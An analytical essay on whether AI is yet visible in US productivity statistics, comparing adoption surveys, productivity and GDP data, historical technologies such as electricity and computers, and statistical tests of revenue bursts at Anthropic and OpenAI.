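A Census Bureau survey asks US firms about their use of AI, but it changed the question in late 2025. Shortly before the change, about 10% of firms reported using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that this share had grown by 68% in the year to September, which implies that it was about 6% a year earlier. The new question defines AI use more broadly, and about 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025. Most of the jump from 10% to 18% came from the new wording, so joining the two series would greatly overstate the growth in adoption over those few months.

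Workers report much higher use. In November 2025, 41% of US workers said they used generative AI for work. The gap is partly because the Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with 100,000 employees, and larger firms may be more likely to use AI. Some workers also use a chatbot without their employer knowing.

Neither survey shows how much people use AI. Workers used it in just under 6% of their working hours, according to Realtid's *AI lyfter inte produktiviteten* (2026). If AI made those hours 25% more productive, total output would rise by 1.5%, spread over the years since people started using it. Realtid reports an estimate that AI has so far added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

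### Has the payoff begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in early 2026 that AI was already raising national productivity. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade. The estimate was high because output had grown strongly while employers had created far fewer jobs than earlier data suggested. He took this as a sign that companies were moving from an investment phase, which can depress measured productivity (the productivity J-curve), to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* includes his caveat that confirming a trend takes several quarters, and discloses that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

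Later data have weakened his case. He relied on GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts productivity growth at 2.3% for 2025, down from 3.2% for 2024, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Part of the difference from his 2.7% may come from the periods compared. The 2.3% figure compares annual averages, while the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) originally gave 2.8% for growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

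The latest figures don't show an acceleration either. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose at 3.7% and hours barely changed, but it was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. A growth rate of 2.3% is therefore normal for the 2020s, though high by the standards of the 2010s.

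*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The economists finished most of their analysis in June, before the third-quarter data, but the timing of productivity growth still supports their conclusion. If AI were the main cause of the pickup, we would expect productivity growth to rise as more people used AI. Instead it was faster in 2024 than in 2025 or in the year to the third quarter of 2026. AI's contribution could still be growing if something else slowed productivity growth at the same time.

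Carollo and colleagues think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity in the long run, and that most of its effect on jobs is still to come.

Output per worker can also rise for reasons other than AI saving people time. In 2025, tighter immigration policy removed many workers from industries with below-average productivity, such as construction, which raises the average even if nobody works faster. Large gaps between output and employment growth are also common. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026).

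The investment boom also raises output per hour. According to San Francisco Fed research cited by Mint, underlying productivity gains are close to zero once the effect of this investment is excluded. This is evidence against broad productivity gains from AI by the start of 2026. But a total near zero can include gains at some firms offset by losses at others, including firms that are still paying staff to reorganise their work around AI.

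The best evidence for Brynjolfsson's view comes from comparing industries. Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that industries whose workers reported saving more time with AI also tended to have faster productivity growth. This comparison avoids some problems with national data, since a recession or a change in interest rates affects many industries at once. But the industries that use AI most also differ from others in ways that could affect productivity. At the end of 2025, about 33% of firms in professional services and 30% in finance used AI, far above the average, according to TechInformed. These industries also use more software of every kind and can more easily let people work from home, so their productivity might have grown faster even without AI. There are too few industries to separate these explanations reliably. The time savings are also workers' own estimates, which can be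 wrong.

### How large an effect would show up?

Quarterly productivity growth varies widely. The bureau first reported 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 and 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026, then raised the second figure to 2.1%. That 0.7-point revision is larger than most estimates of AI's annual contribution to productivity growth.

GDP revisions are just as large. On 25 November 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) attributes much of the increase to new data on software prices. If software was cheaper than statisticians thought, companies must have bought more of it. The 3.6% productivity figure came out before this revision and will probably rise by about a percentage point, even though the work it measures hasn't changed.

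To see how long an AI effect might stay hidden, suppose that quarterly growth, at an annual rate, typically strays from its average by 3 percentage points. The average of n quarters then typically strays by 3/√n. A common rule of thumb is to take a change seriously only if it is at least twice as large as this. An effect of d percentage points therefore takes about (6/d)² quarters to detect:

| Lasting rise in annual productivity growth | Time needed to detect it |
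|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 144 years |
| 0.5 points | 36 years |
| 1 point | 9 years |
| 2 points | 2¼ years |
| 3 points | 1 year |

Halving the effect quadruples the time needed to detect it. The table is optimistic because it assumes we know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Even then, an effect of the stated size would pass the test by the listed date only about half the time. But small effects may appear sooner than the table shows, because some measurement errors cancel out over longer periods. If statisticians overestimate output in one quarter, growth in the next will look too low.

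By this test, even the pickup since 2019 is uncertain. For nearly seven years, productivity growth has been 0.7 percentage points higher than in the previous cycle, but an increase of that size would take about 18 years to detect. Measuring AI's share of the increase is even harder, because the test can detect a change in growth but can't identify its cause.

Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, an effect that would take more than 1,800 years to detect. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is about 0.7 points a year, which would also take far longer to detect than the decade it covers. If either forecast is right, economists probably won't be able to settle the argument with national productivity data while it still matters. But in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15% a year, the change would be obvious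 within a quarter or two.

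## How did the gains from earlier technologies arrive?

Electricity and computers both spread for decades before US productivity growth picked up, and each pickup lasted about ten years. Internet revenue, by contrast, grew fastest when the industry was tiny and about a tenth as fast after 2000. AI's small effect on national productivity so far is normal for the early years of an important technology, although an unimportant technology would also have a small effect.

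### Electricity

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but American factories took about forty years to get most of their power from electric motors. The shares below come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in US factories |
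|---|---|
| About 1890 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Productivity gains were small at first. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 0.7% a year from 1889 to 1909, 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, and about 2% a year from 1929 to 1937.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Early buyers of electric motors often kept this layout and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of production, so materials moved through the plant faster. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings and change one department without stopping the others. But these changes usually required a new factory, which made little sense for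 an owner whose old one still worked. The real price of electricity also fell slowly at first, by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, compared with 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

Electricity's share of factory power grew fastest, in percentage terms, while it was still small. It more than doubled between 1899 and 1904, but this switched only 6% of factory power to electricity. In the 1920s the share grew by only about half, but this switched nearly 30%. David notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after half of production has switched to it. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, so most producers switch around the halfway point, and each switch raises productivity by a larger percentage as total costs fall. If a new method needs half the inputs of the old one, the first tenth of production to switch raises productivity by 5.3%, and the sixth tenth raises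 it by 7.1%.

The surge had causes besides electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers for longer. In Britain, where factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, TFP growth in manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% in 1924–37. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American high schools, which produced many workers who could learn new routines quickly. Britain also had an overvalued currency and had lost export markets, so the comparison can't show how much schooling mattered.

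### The productivity J-curve

Factory owners had to pay people to plan new layouts and retrain workers. National accounts record those wages as a cost but don't count the better-organised factory as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this omission makes productivity growth look too slow while firms reorganise around a new technology, and too fast once the reorganisation raises output. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, forming a J.

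Suppose a firm has 100 employees, who each make $100,000 worth of products a year. It adopts a new technology, and for two years ten employees redesign how the firm works instead of making products. From the third year, all 100 make products again, and each makes $110,000 worth a year.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees making products | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Measured output | $10 million | $9 million | $11 million |
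| Measured output per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Reorganisation work, valued at cost | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| Output including reorganisation | $10 million | $10 million | $11 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 22% in the third. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as investment, they would see no change at first and then a 10% increase.

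Even that 10% rise in official TFP overstates the true growth, because it leaves out the $2 million the firm invested in the reorganisation. If an investment like this has to earn 20% a year, $400,000 of the extra $1 million is the return on it, so true TFP has risen by 6%.

Nobody records how much companies spend on the training and new routines that come with computers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. If each extra $1 of computers goes with $3 of extra market value, the other $2 would mostly represent the training and routines. But if investors are too optimistic about technology companies, the estimate will be too high.

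The theory is also hard to test early, because a reorganisation that will fail produces the same dip as one that will succeed. David warns that firms can spend heavily on methods they later abandon, and that nothing guarantees a payoff.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US total factor productivity grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared economists facing this puzzle to an observer in 1900, when electricity supplied about 5% of factory power and would take two more decades to supply half.

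Companies also found computers hard to use well. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times the purchase price, and even writing a business letter involved style sheets, file servers and backup copies.

Another economist, Daniel Sichel, gave the simpler explanation that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. Growth accounting calculates an input's contribution to output growth by multiplying its growth rate by its share of income. From 1987 to 1993, computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and had a 0.9% share of income, while software grew by about 15% a year and had a 0.7% share. Together they added 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.26 percentage points a year. As David points out, this explains why computers hadn't raised growth much, but not why TFP growth had collapsed.

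US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to 1995, 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% a year over the next decade. Growth accounting estimates attribute roughly half of the 1995–2004 growth to information technology, partly because workers had more and better computers, and partly because the computer industry became much more efficient. Both contributions fell sharply after 2004.

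Productivity growth also slowed outside the United States. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the same research as the paper, Syverson (2022) reports that it slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. But the 2008 financial crisis also hit many of these countries, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the gains from computers ran out everywhere at once.

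Hidden investment explains little of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years, while growth in output per hour had slowed by about 1.5 points. Because the gap widened, the payoff phase of the J-curve, when official figures should overstate growth, had not arrived by 2017.

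### The internet

Erdil puts the worldwide revenue of internet companies at under $1 billion in 1990, $800 billion in 2000 and under $10 trillion in 2025. Revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s. Since then it has grown by at most 11% a year on average, before adjusting for inflation.

Erdil gives no source for these figures, and $800 billion looks far too high for companies that did business mainly online. Amazon's sales in 2000 were under $3 billion. The total probably includes much of what telephone companies and equipment makers earned. If so, the growth rate for the 1990s depends partly on when those firms began to count as internet companies. The slowdown is hard to doubt, because another ten years of annual doubling would have taken revenue to about $800 trillion, many times world output.

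Growth in dollars did not slow down. By Erdil's figures, annual revenue rose by an average of about $80 billion each year in the 1990s and by up to $370 billion each year since. If annual revenue is now close to $10 trillion, more than 90% of that annual revenue was added after the boom ended.

### Surges that economists dated afterwards

Economists now date the start of the computer surge to 1995, but few recognised it at the time. In January 2000, when the surge was already half over by today's dating, David put its start in 1997 and wrote that even optimistic academic economists were waiting to see whether it would last.

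Choosing a surge's dates after seeing the data makes it look more significant than it is. If quarterly growth varies at random by the 3 percentage points assumed earlier, a nine-year average will typically differ from the long-run average by about half a point. But an economist who searches 75 years of such data for the best nine-year stretch will typically find one about a full point above average by chance alone. From 1995 to 2004, growth was about 1.3 points faster than in the periods on either side, which is not much more than chance could produce. Growth accounting provides better evidence that the surge was real, because it traces much of the surge to computers.

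The evidence for the factory surge of the 1920s is stronger. The surge was much larger, and TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, so a few unusual industries can't explain it. Yet even this surge barely shows in averages that cover longer periods and the whole private economy. One such estimate, which adjusts for changes in the quality of labour and capital, puts TFP growth at about 1.4% a year both from 1890 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1966.

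Statisticians have also revised the data. Figures published in 1998 put growth in output per hour at only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, while later figures put it at about 1.5% a year for the first half of the 1990s. The periods and industries differ slightly, but part of the upward revision came from a 1999 decision to count software as investment.

The switch to *hedonic* price indices, which adjust for features such as speed, moved measured TFP gains from the firms that used computers to the firms that made them. Say a company sells 1,000 computers at $2,000 each in two successive years, but the second year's machines are twice as fast. An index of the price per machine shows no change in output. A hedonic index shows that the price has halved and output has doubled, so the computer maker's measured productivity rises sharply. A bank that buys the faster machines is also counted as getting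 twice as much computer capital, so statisticians credit more of the bank's growth to its equipment and less to TFP.

Price errors could also have made the slowdown before 1995 look worse than it was. A commission on the US consumer price index estimated in the 1990s that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. David tested how much an error like this could explain by adding 0.6 to 1.1 points to annual output growth after 1966 and nothing before then. With that adjustment, TFP growth still slowed by 0.3 to 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the unadjusted data.

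Economists also identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight, so their lists leave out technologies that once seemed just as promising but had little economic effect. These lists now range from the waterwheel to the laser, and David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

### Abrupt jumps

Some technologies arrived with no long build-up. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a speed record had been rising by 1 mile an hour each year and a new machine beat it by 150, that would be a 150-year jump. The group found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop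 flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons.

About 32% of the trends contained a jump of this size. AI Impacts (2015) treats this as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps.

Jumps were much more common in individual features of products, such as the size of ships, than in how well products did their main job. None of the six trends in product performance had a large jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

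Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. A reply to the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people who use cost to make the bomb look like gradual progress have picked the measure to fit their story, because what mattered was that such a dense source of energy was possible at all. This is a good objection for military power, but cost is usually the right measure for economic value, and a jump in what a technology can do may not bring a jump in what it is worth.

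Changes in growth rates may matter more for the economy than single jumps. The rate of progress changed fairly sharply in fifteen of the 38 trends, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the invention of the printing press, for example, book production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Grace describes the link between jumps and growth rates as a quick observation that needs checking.

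### What carries over to AI

AI spreads through phones, computers and internet connections that people already have, so its spread doesn't depend on new power stations or factories. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, US workers were using AI in just under 6% of their working hours. Electric motors reached 5% of factory power about eighteen years after the first power stations opened. A share of working hours and a share of factory power are different measures, but the difference in speed is large.

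Reorganising work will probably take longer than getting access to AI. Software developers who use AI to write code much faster, but still review and test it by hand, resemble the factory owners who used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Unlike the electric motor, AI can do some of the reorganising itself. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, for example, or draft instructions for a new procedure.

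Forty years is therefore a poor forecast for AI, and David warned against such forecasts even when the numbers seemed to match. Computers' share of business equipment services grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. Electric motors that drove factory machinery had spread at almost the same rate, 26.2% a year, from 1899 to 1914. He thought such matches were more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common cause, and that the timing of later gains would depend on decisions companies and governments had yet to make.

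Even if AI brings large gains, overall productivity growth may not rise at first. Baily and colleagues point out that current growth still includes fading gains from earlier information technology. If those gains shrink by half a percentage point a year while AI adds half a point, the national growth figures will not change.

The gains could also come suddenly if AI has to reach a certain standard before it is useful for a job. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they were no use for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one had the range to fly it without stopping. That plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. An AI agent might likewise improve steadily for years but be of little use for a job that requires a full day of unsupervised work until it is reliable enough to finish one.

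## Do AI's gains look concentrated in short periods in hindsight?

Most of the money Anthropic and OpenAI have ever earned came in the past year. Growth at a steady rate would have produced the same result if it was fast enough, because most of the total would still have come near the end. In a real burst, the growth rate rises for a while. OpenAI had one in 2023, and Anthropic probably had one in the first half of 2026, though its accounts alone aren't enough to confirm it.

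### The latest year's share

If AI's annual value multiplies by r every year and the latest year's value is V, the values of earlier years, going backward, are V/r, V/r², and so on. All the years together sum to V/(1 − 1/r), so the latest year's share of all value to date is 1 − 1/r.

| Growth | Share of all value that came in the latest year | Time in which the latest half arrived |
|---|---|---|
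| 2% a year | 2% | 35 years |
| 58% a year | 37% | 18 months |
| Doubling every year | 50% | 12 months |
| Tripling every year | 67% | 8 months |
| Tenfold every year | 90% | 4 months |

The share of gains that came in the most recent year depends only on the growth rate. If a technology's value grows tenfold a year, 90% of the gains to date came in the past twelve months, and the same was true a year earlier.

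Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Adding its revenue since then gives a total of about $38 billion by the end of September 2026. About 87% of that total came in the first nine months of 2026, and half came after about mid-June. By the end of September 2025, Anthropic had earned $3 billion in total, and a similar share, 86%, had come in the previous nine months.

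How concentrated the gains look also depends on what we count. The 58% in the table is how much Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI grew in the year to July 2026, so surplus is much less concentrated than Anthropic's revenue. Including older uses of AI spreads the gains out further. If machine learning has earned Google $21 billion a year from advertising since 2023 (a tenth of its 2021 advertising revenue, as supposed earlier), adding this to Anthropic's revenue cuts the share earned in the last nine months from 87% to 42%.

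### Testing for a change in growth

On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line and a burst is a steeper stretch. Real data never fall exactly on a line, so we need a way to decide whether a bend is more than noise. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's run rate by comparing a single exponential, which has one growth rate throughout, with a model made of two segments that have different growth rates and meet at a break.

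The two-segment model always fits at least as well, since it can use the same growth rate twice. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) corrects for this by penalising each extra parameter, meaning each number that the model can adjust to fit the data. For a line fitted to logarithms with normally distributed errors, it is (apart from a constant)

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. A second segment adds two parameters, a growth rate and the date of the break, so it lowers the BIC only if it reduces S by more than 37% with ten data points, or more than 17% with forty.

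The test put the break at the end of 2023, when growth fell from 13.8-fold a year to 3.2-fold. The 90% intervals are far apart (9.5 to 20 before the break and 3.0 to 3.4 after it), so the slowdown is hard to doubt.

OpenAI's burst therefore ended while its revenue was still small. Almost three-quarters of all the revenue it had earned by the end of 2025 came in that year alone, so dating the burst by dollars would put it two years too late.

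In early 2026 Epoch AI ran a similar test on Anthropic. A single exponential of about 10-fold a year fitted the data very well. The two-segment model, in which growth slowed to 7-fold a year after a break in July 2025, fitted somewhat better. Epoch AI gave a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1 for the break, which it called weak evidence.

Anthropic's accounts later confirmed the slowdown. Revenue grew 76% in the third quarter of 2025 and 48% in the fourth, together equivalent to 6.7-fold a year. It then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. If growth had stayed at 7-fold a year, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in December 2026. Instead, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it ahead by the end of March, with a run rate of about $30 billion out of a combined total of roughly $55 billion. The test had correctly detected a change in growth but gave little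 indication of how long the change would last.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports revenue of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025 and $1,163 million for the first half, which leaves $376 million for the first quarter. Combined with the later quarters in Anthropic's accounts, these figures give quarterly growth of 109%, 76%, 48%, 132%, 144% and 47%, starting in the second quarter of 2025.

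At the end of June 2026, this looked like a real burst. Over the six quarters up to then, the BIC favours a break at the end of 2025 by about 6 to 1, with growth of 74% a quarter before the break and 127% after it.

The third quarter reverses the result. With seven quarters, the BIC favours a single exponential by almost 3 to 1. This line rises by 90% a quarter, and revenue was never more than 25% away from it. (If we don't penalise the model for choosing the date of the break, the two models tie.)

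A burst can also be temporary, so a fairer test would let growth speed up at the end of 2025 and slow down again after June. This model does very slightly better than the single exponential, by 1.4 to 1, but it uses six parameters to describe seven quarters, so it would fit almost any data. If revenue grows by 47% again in the fourth quarter, the BIC will favour a temporary burst by about 10 to 1. In October, the run rate grew at a pace of 48% a quarter, which is consistent with this.

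All of these odds are probably too extreme. The BIC formula assumes that errors are independent, but a company that wins customers in one quarter usually keeps them in the next, so one lucky quarter raises every later point. A simpler check uses only the six growth rates. In a random order, the two highest would be next to each other one time in three.

The customers who violated Anthropic's usage policies could also account for some of the apparent burst. They probably brought in around $2 billion by the end of September. If all of it had come in the second quarter, growth without them would have been about 100% in that quarter and 80% in the next, which would make the burst look much weaker. This is an extreme case, since it assumes they paid nothing in the other two quarters.

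Price cuts explain little of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. With the same usage but without those reductions, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

### Was it only Anthropic?

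In the 1920s, factory productivity growth sped up in almost every group of industries. By contrast, AI revenue growth sped up at only one of the two leading companies in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18%, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*, while Anthropic's grew by 144%. In the third quarter, OpenAI's growth rose to nearly 50%, about the same as Anthropic's.

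The burst is too large to be explained by customers switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. Some may have switched, which would raise Anthropic's growth without creating new spending on AI. But if OpenAI had kept growing 3.2-fold a year, its second-quarter revenue would have been less than $1 billion higher, whereas Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in that quarter.

Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Their combined revenue grew by about 75% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The third-quarter rate is equivalent to 4.7-fold growth a year, the same rate You and Bye found for the companies' combined run rate in 2025. So the combined figures also show unusually fast growth in the spring, followed by a return to the earlier pace.

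You and Bye estimate that the combined run rate grew at a pace of 7.5-fold a year from the start of 2026 until August. This is probably too high, because it relies on the doubtful $40 billion estimate for OpenAI. If OpenAI's run rate was $30 billion, the pace was about 6.4-fold, which is still faster than in 2025. OpenAI also counts only its cut of sales through cloud platforms, while Anthropic counts the full price, but this difference affects the total more than its growth.

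### When checking stops being worthwhile

Growth could speed up if AI becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking its work. Infante illustrates this in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* with a firm that translates non-fiction books. A typical book has 5,000 sentences and takes a translator 300 hours, which costs $18,000 at $60 an hour.

A machine can also translate the book for almost nothing, but it gets some sentences wrong. The firm can pay a translator $6,000 to spend 100 hours comparing the two texts, plus more to redo the wrong sentences. Or it can publish the machine's version unchecked and lose $50 in future business for every wrong sentence. Infante admits that the $50 is arbitrary.

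If redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it in the first place, and a fraction e of the sentences are wrong, the three options cost:

- Human translation: $18,000
- Machine translation with checking: $6,000 + $18,000 × e
- Machine translation without checking: $250,000 × e

Checking and correcting a machine translation becomes cheaper than human translation once the machine gets a third of the sentences right (Infante's own figure is a little over 35%). Publishing it unchecked becomes cheapest once about 97.4% are right. The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

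| Year | Sentences wrong | Cheapest method | Cost per book | Translator's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | Check and correct | $17,520 | 292 |
| 1 | 32% | Check and correct | $11,760 | 196 |
| 2 | 16% | Check and correct | $8,880 | 148 |
| 3 | 8% | Check and correct | $7,440 | 124 |
| 4 | 4% | Check and correct | $6,720 | 112 |
| 5 | 2% | Publish unchecked | $5,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 1% | Publish unchecked | $2,500 | 0 |
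| 7 | 0.5% | Publish unchecked | $1,250 | 0 |

The machine improves at a steady rate, but the savings come in two bursts. The cost falls by $5,760 in the first year but by only $720 in the fourth, because checking still costs $6,000 no matter how good the machine gets. Then the firm stops checking, and in the sixth year the cost falls by $2,500.

Working hours change much more abruptly than costs. At the crossover, the translator's hours fall at once from about 108 to zero, but the firm's costs don't jump because it is indifferent between paying for those hours and accepting about 129 wrong sentences.

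The vendor's revenue may not jump either. The firm already runs every book through the machine in year 0, so it doesn't need more machine translation when it stops checking the output. Revenue rises if cheaper translation leads the firm to translate more books, or if the vendor can charge more for a reliable product. Removing the human could matter more in software development, where one person can supervise only so many agents but a company could run any number that need no supervision.

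Infante's real-world example is Waymo, a self-driving car company. Its cars could complete some demonstration routes without help in 2010, but the public couldn't ride in them without a human monitor until about ten years later. Until then, the technology could only assist a driver. Removing the monitor made a new business possible, a taxi fleet that runs all day with very little labour.

You and Bye suggest that something similar may have happened with coding agents when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The timing fits, since Anthropic's growth was at its slowest that quarter and then more than doubled. But developers still review most of what agents write, so this was probably closer to Infante's first threshold, where AI becomes worth using if people check its work, than to his second.

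### Launches and new computers

A product launch can also start a burst by making existing technology easier to use. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, but ChatGPT let people use a language model without writing any software. OpenAI's revenue was only $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month, according to a report cited by You and Bye. The next year it was over $1 billion. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the new product and how much from the better model.

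In its prospectus, Anthropic likewise attributes its growth partly to new products, including Claude Code and Claude Cowork, according to The Tribune. This is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT case. Claude Code was already on sale in 2025, when Anthropic's growth was slowing, so the product's launch alone can't explain a burst that began in 2026.

Revenue can also jump when a company gets more computers. Suppose demand for an AI service rises 10% every month, but the company is already serving as many customers as it can. Its revenue will stay flat until a new data centre opens, then rise suddenly as the company serves the customers it had been turning away. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

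But Anthropic's computing spending did not follow the burst. It rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third.

| 2026 | Growth in computing costs | Growth in revenue | Revenue per $1 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | | 132% | $1.41 |
| Second quarter | about 70% | 144% | $2.06 |
| Third quarter | about 77% | 47% | $1.71 |

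Anthropic's computing costs grew slightly faster in the third quarter, while its revenue growth fell. In the second quarter, most of the revenue growth beyond the normal pace came from earning more on each dollar of computing. Anthropic could have done this by raising prices, running its models more efficiently, or using more of its computers to serve customers instead of training new models.

Costs are an imperfect measure of capacity, however. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so its capacity probably grew by less than 77%. A shortage of computers could therefore have contributed to the slowdown, even if new computers didn't cause the burst.

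The world's supply of AI computing has grown more smoothly than Anthropic's revenue. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, their computing can grow suddenly only if chip production does too, and expanding production takes longer than signing a contract with a cloud company.

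### What smooths the total

Thresholds make individual tasks change suddenly, but an economy contains many tasks with different thresholds. In the translation example, if a wrong sentence costs the firm $10, it can stop checking when 81% of sentences are right. If a wrong sentence costs $500, as it might in a medical manual, the firm can stop only when 99.8% are right. With the error rate halving every year, the machine reaches the second threshold more than six years after the first. Infante likewise says that varied tasks would smooth the sharp transitions in his own model.

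Suppose AI can eventually do 100 kinds of task, and each adds $1 billion a year once AI can do it. If these tasks become possible at even intervals over ten years, annual value rises by $10 billion each year. But if 40 of them become possible as soon as agents can work for an hour without supervision, annual value jumps by $40 billion at that point. Whether annual value jumps depends on how many tasks become possible with the same new ability.

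An unusually large number of software tasks need the same abilities from AI. Writing a new feature, fixing a bug and updating old code all need an agent that can read a large codebase and run tests, and the same developers do all three. A sudden rise in revenue from coding agents is therefore more plausible than one across all office work at once, since a lawyer and an accountant may need different things from AI.

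Slow adoption smooths the gains further. If those 40 tasks become possible at once but a fifth of the eventual customers start using AI for them each year, the $40 billion arrives over five years, at $8 billion a year. A small company would still see large percentage growth. With $2 billion in revenue, it would grow fivefold in the first year, while a company with $80 billion would grow by 10%.

A series of separate bursts could look like steady growth. Adoption of each product usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again. Growth curves are often several S-curves stacked on top of one another, as noted by You and Bye. Suppose a company launches a product every year, and each eventually earns ten times as much as the one before. Growth from each new product makes up for the slowdown in the last, so total revenue can stay close to a straight line on a logarithmic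 scale. Anthropic's annual figures would have given this impression before it published its accounts, since its revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025.

### False steps from reporting dates

Before AI companies published accounts, nearly all the data on their revenue came from run rates reported in the press, and dating these figures wrongly by a few weeks can create an apparent burst of growth. Suppose a company's run rate grows at a steady tenfold a year, from $1 billion at the end of March to $1.78 billion at the end of June and $3.16 billion at the end of September. A newspaper publishes the June figure at the end of July, and an analyst mistakenly assigns it to the publication date. Growth then appears to be 5.6-fold a year up to the end of July and 32-fold a year after it.

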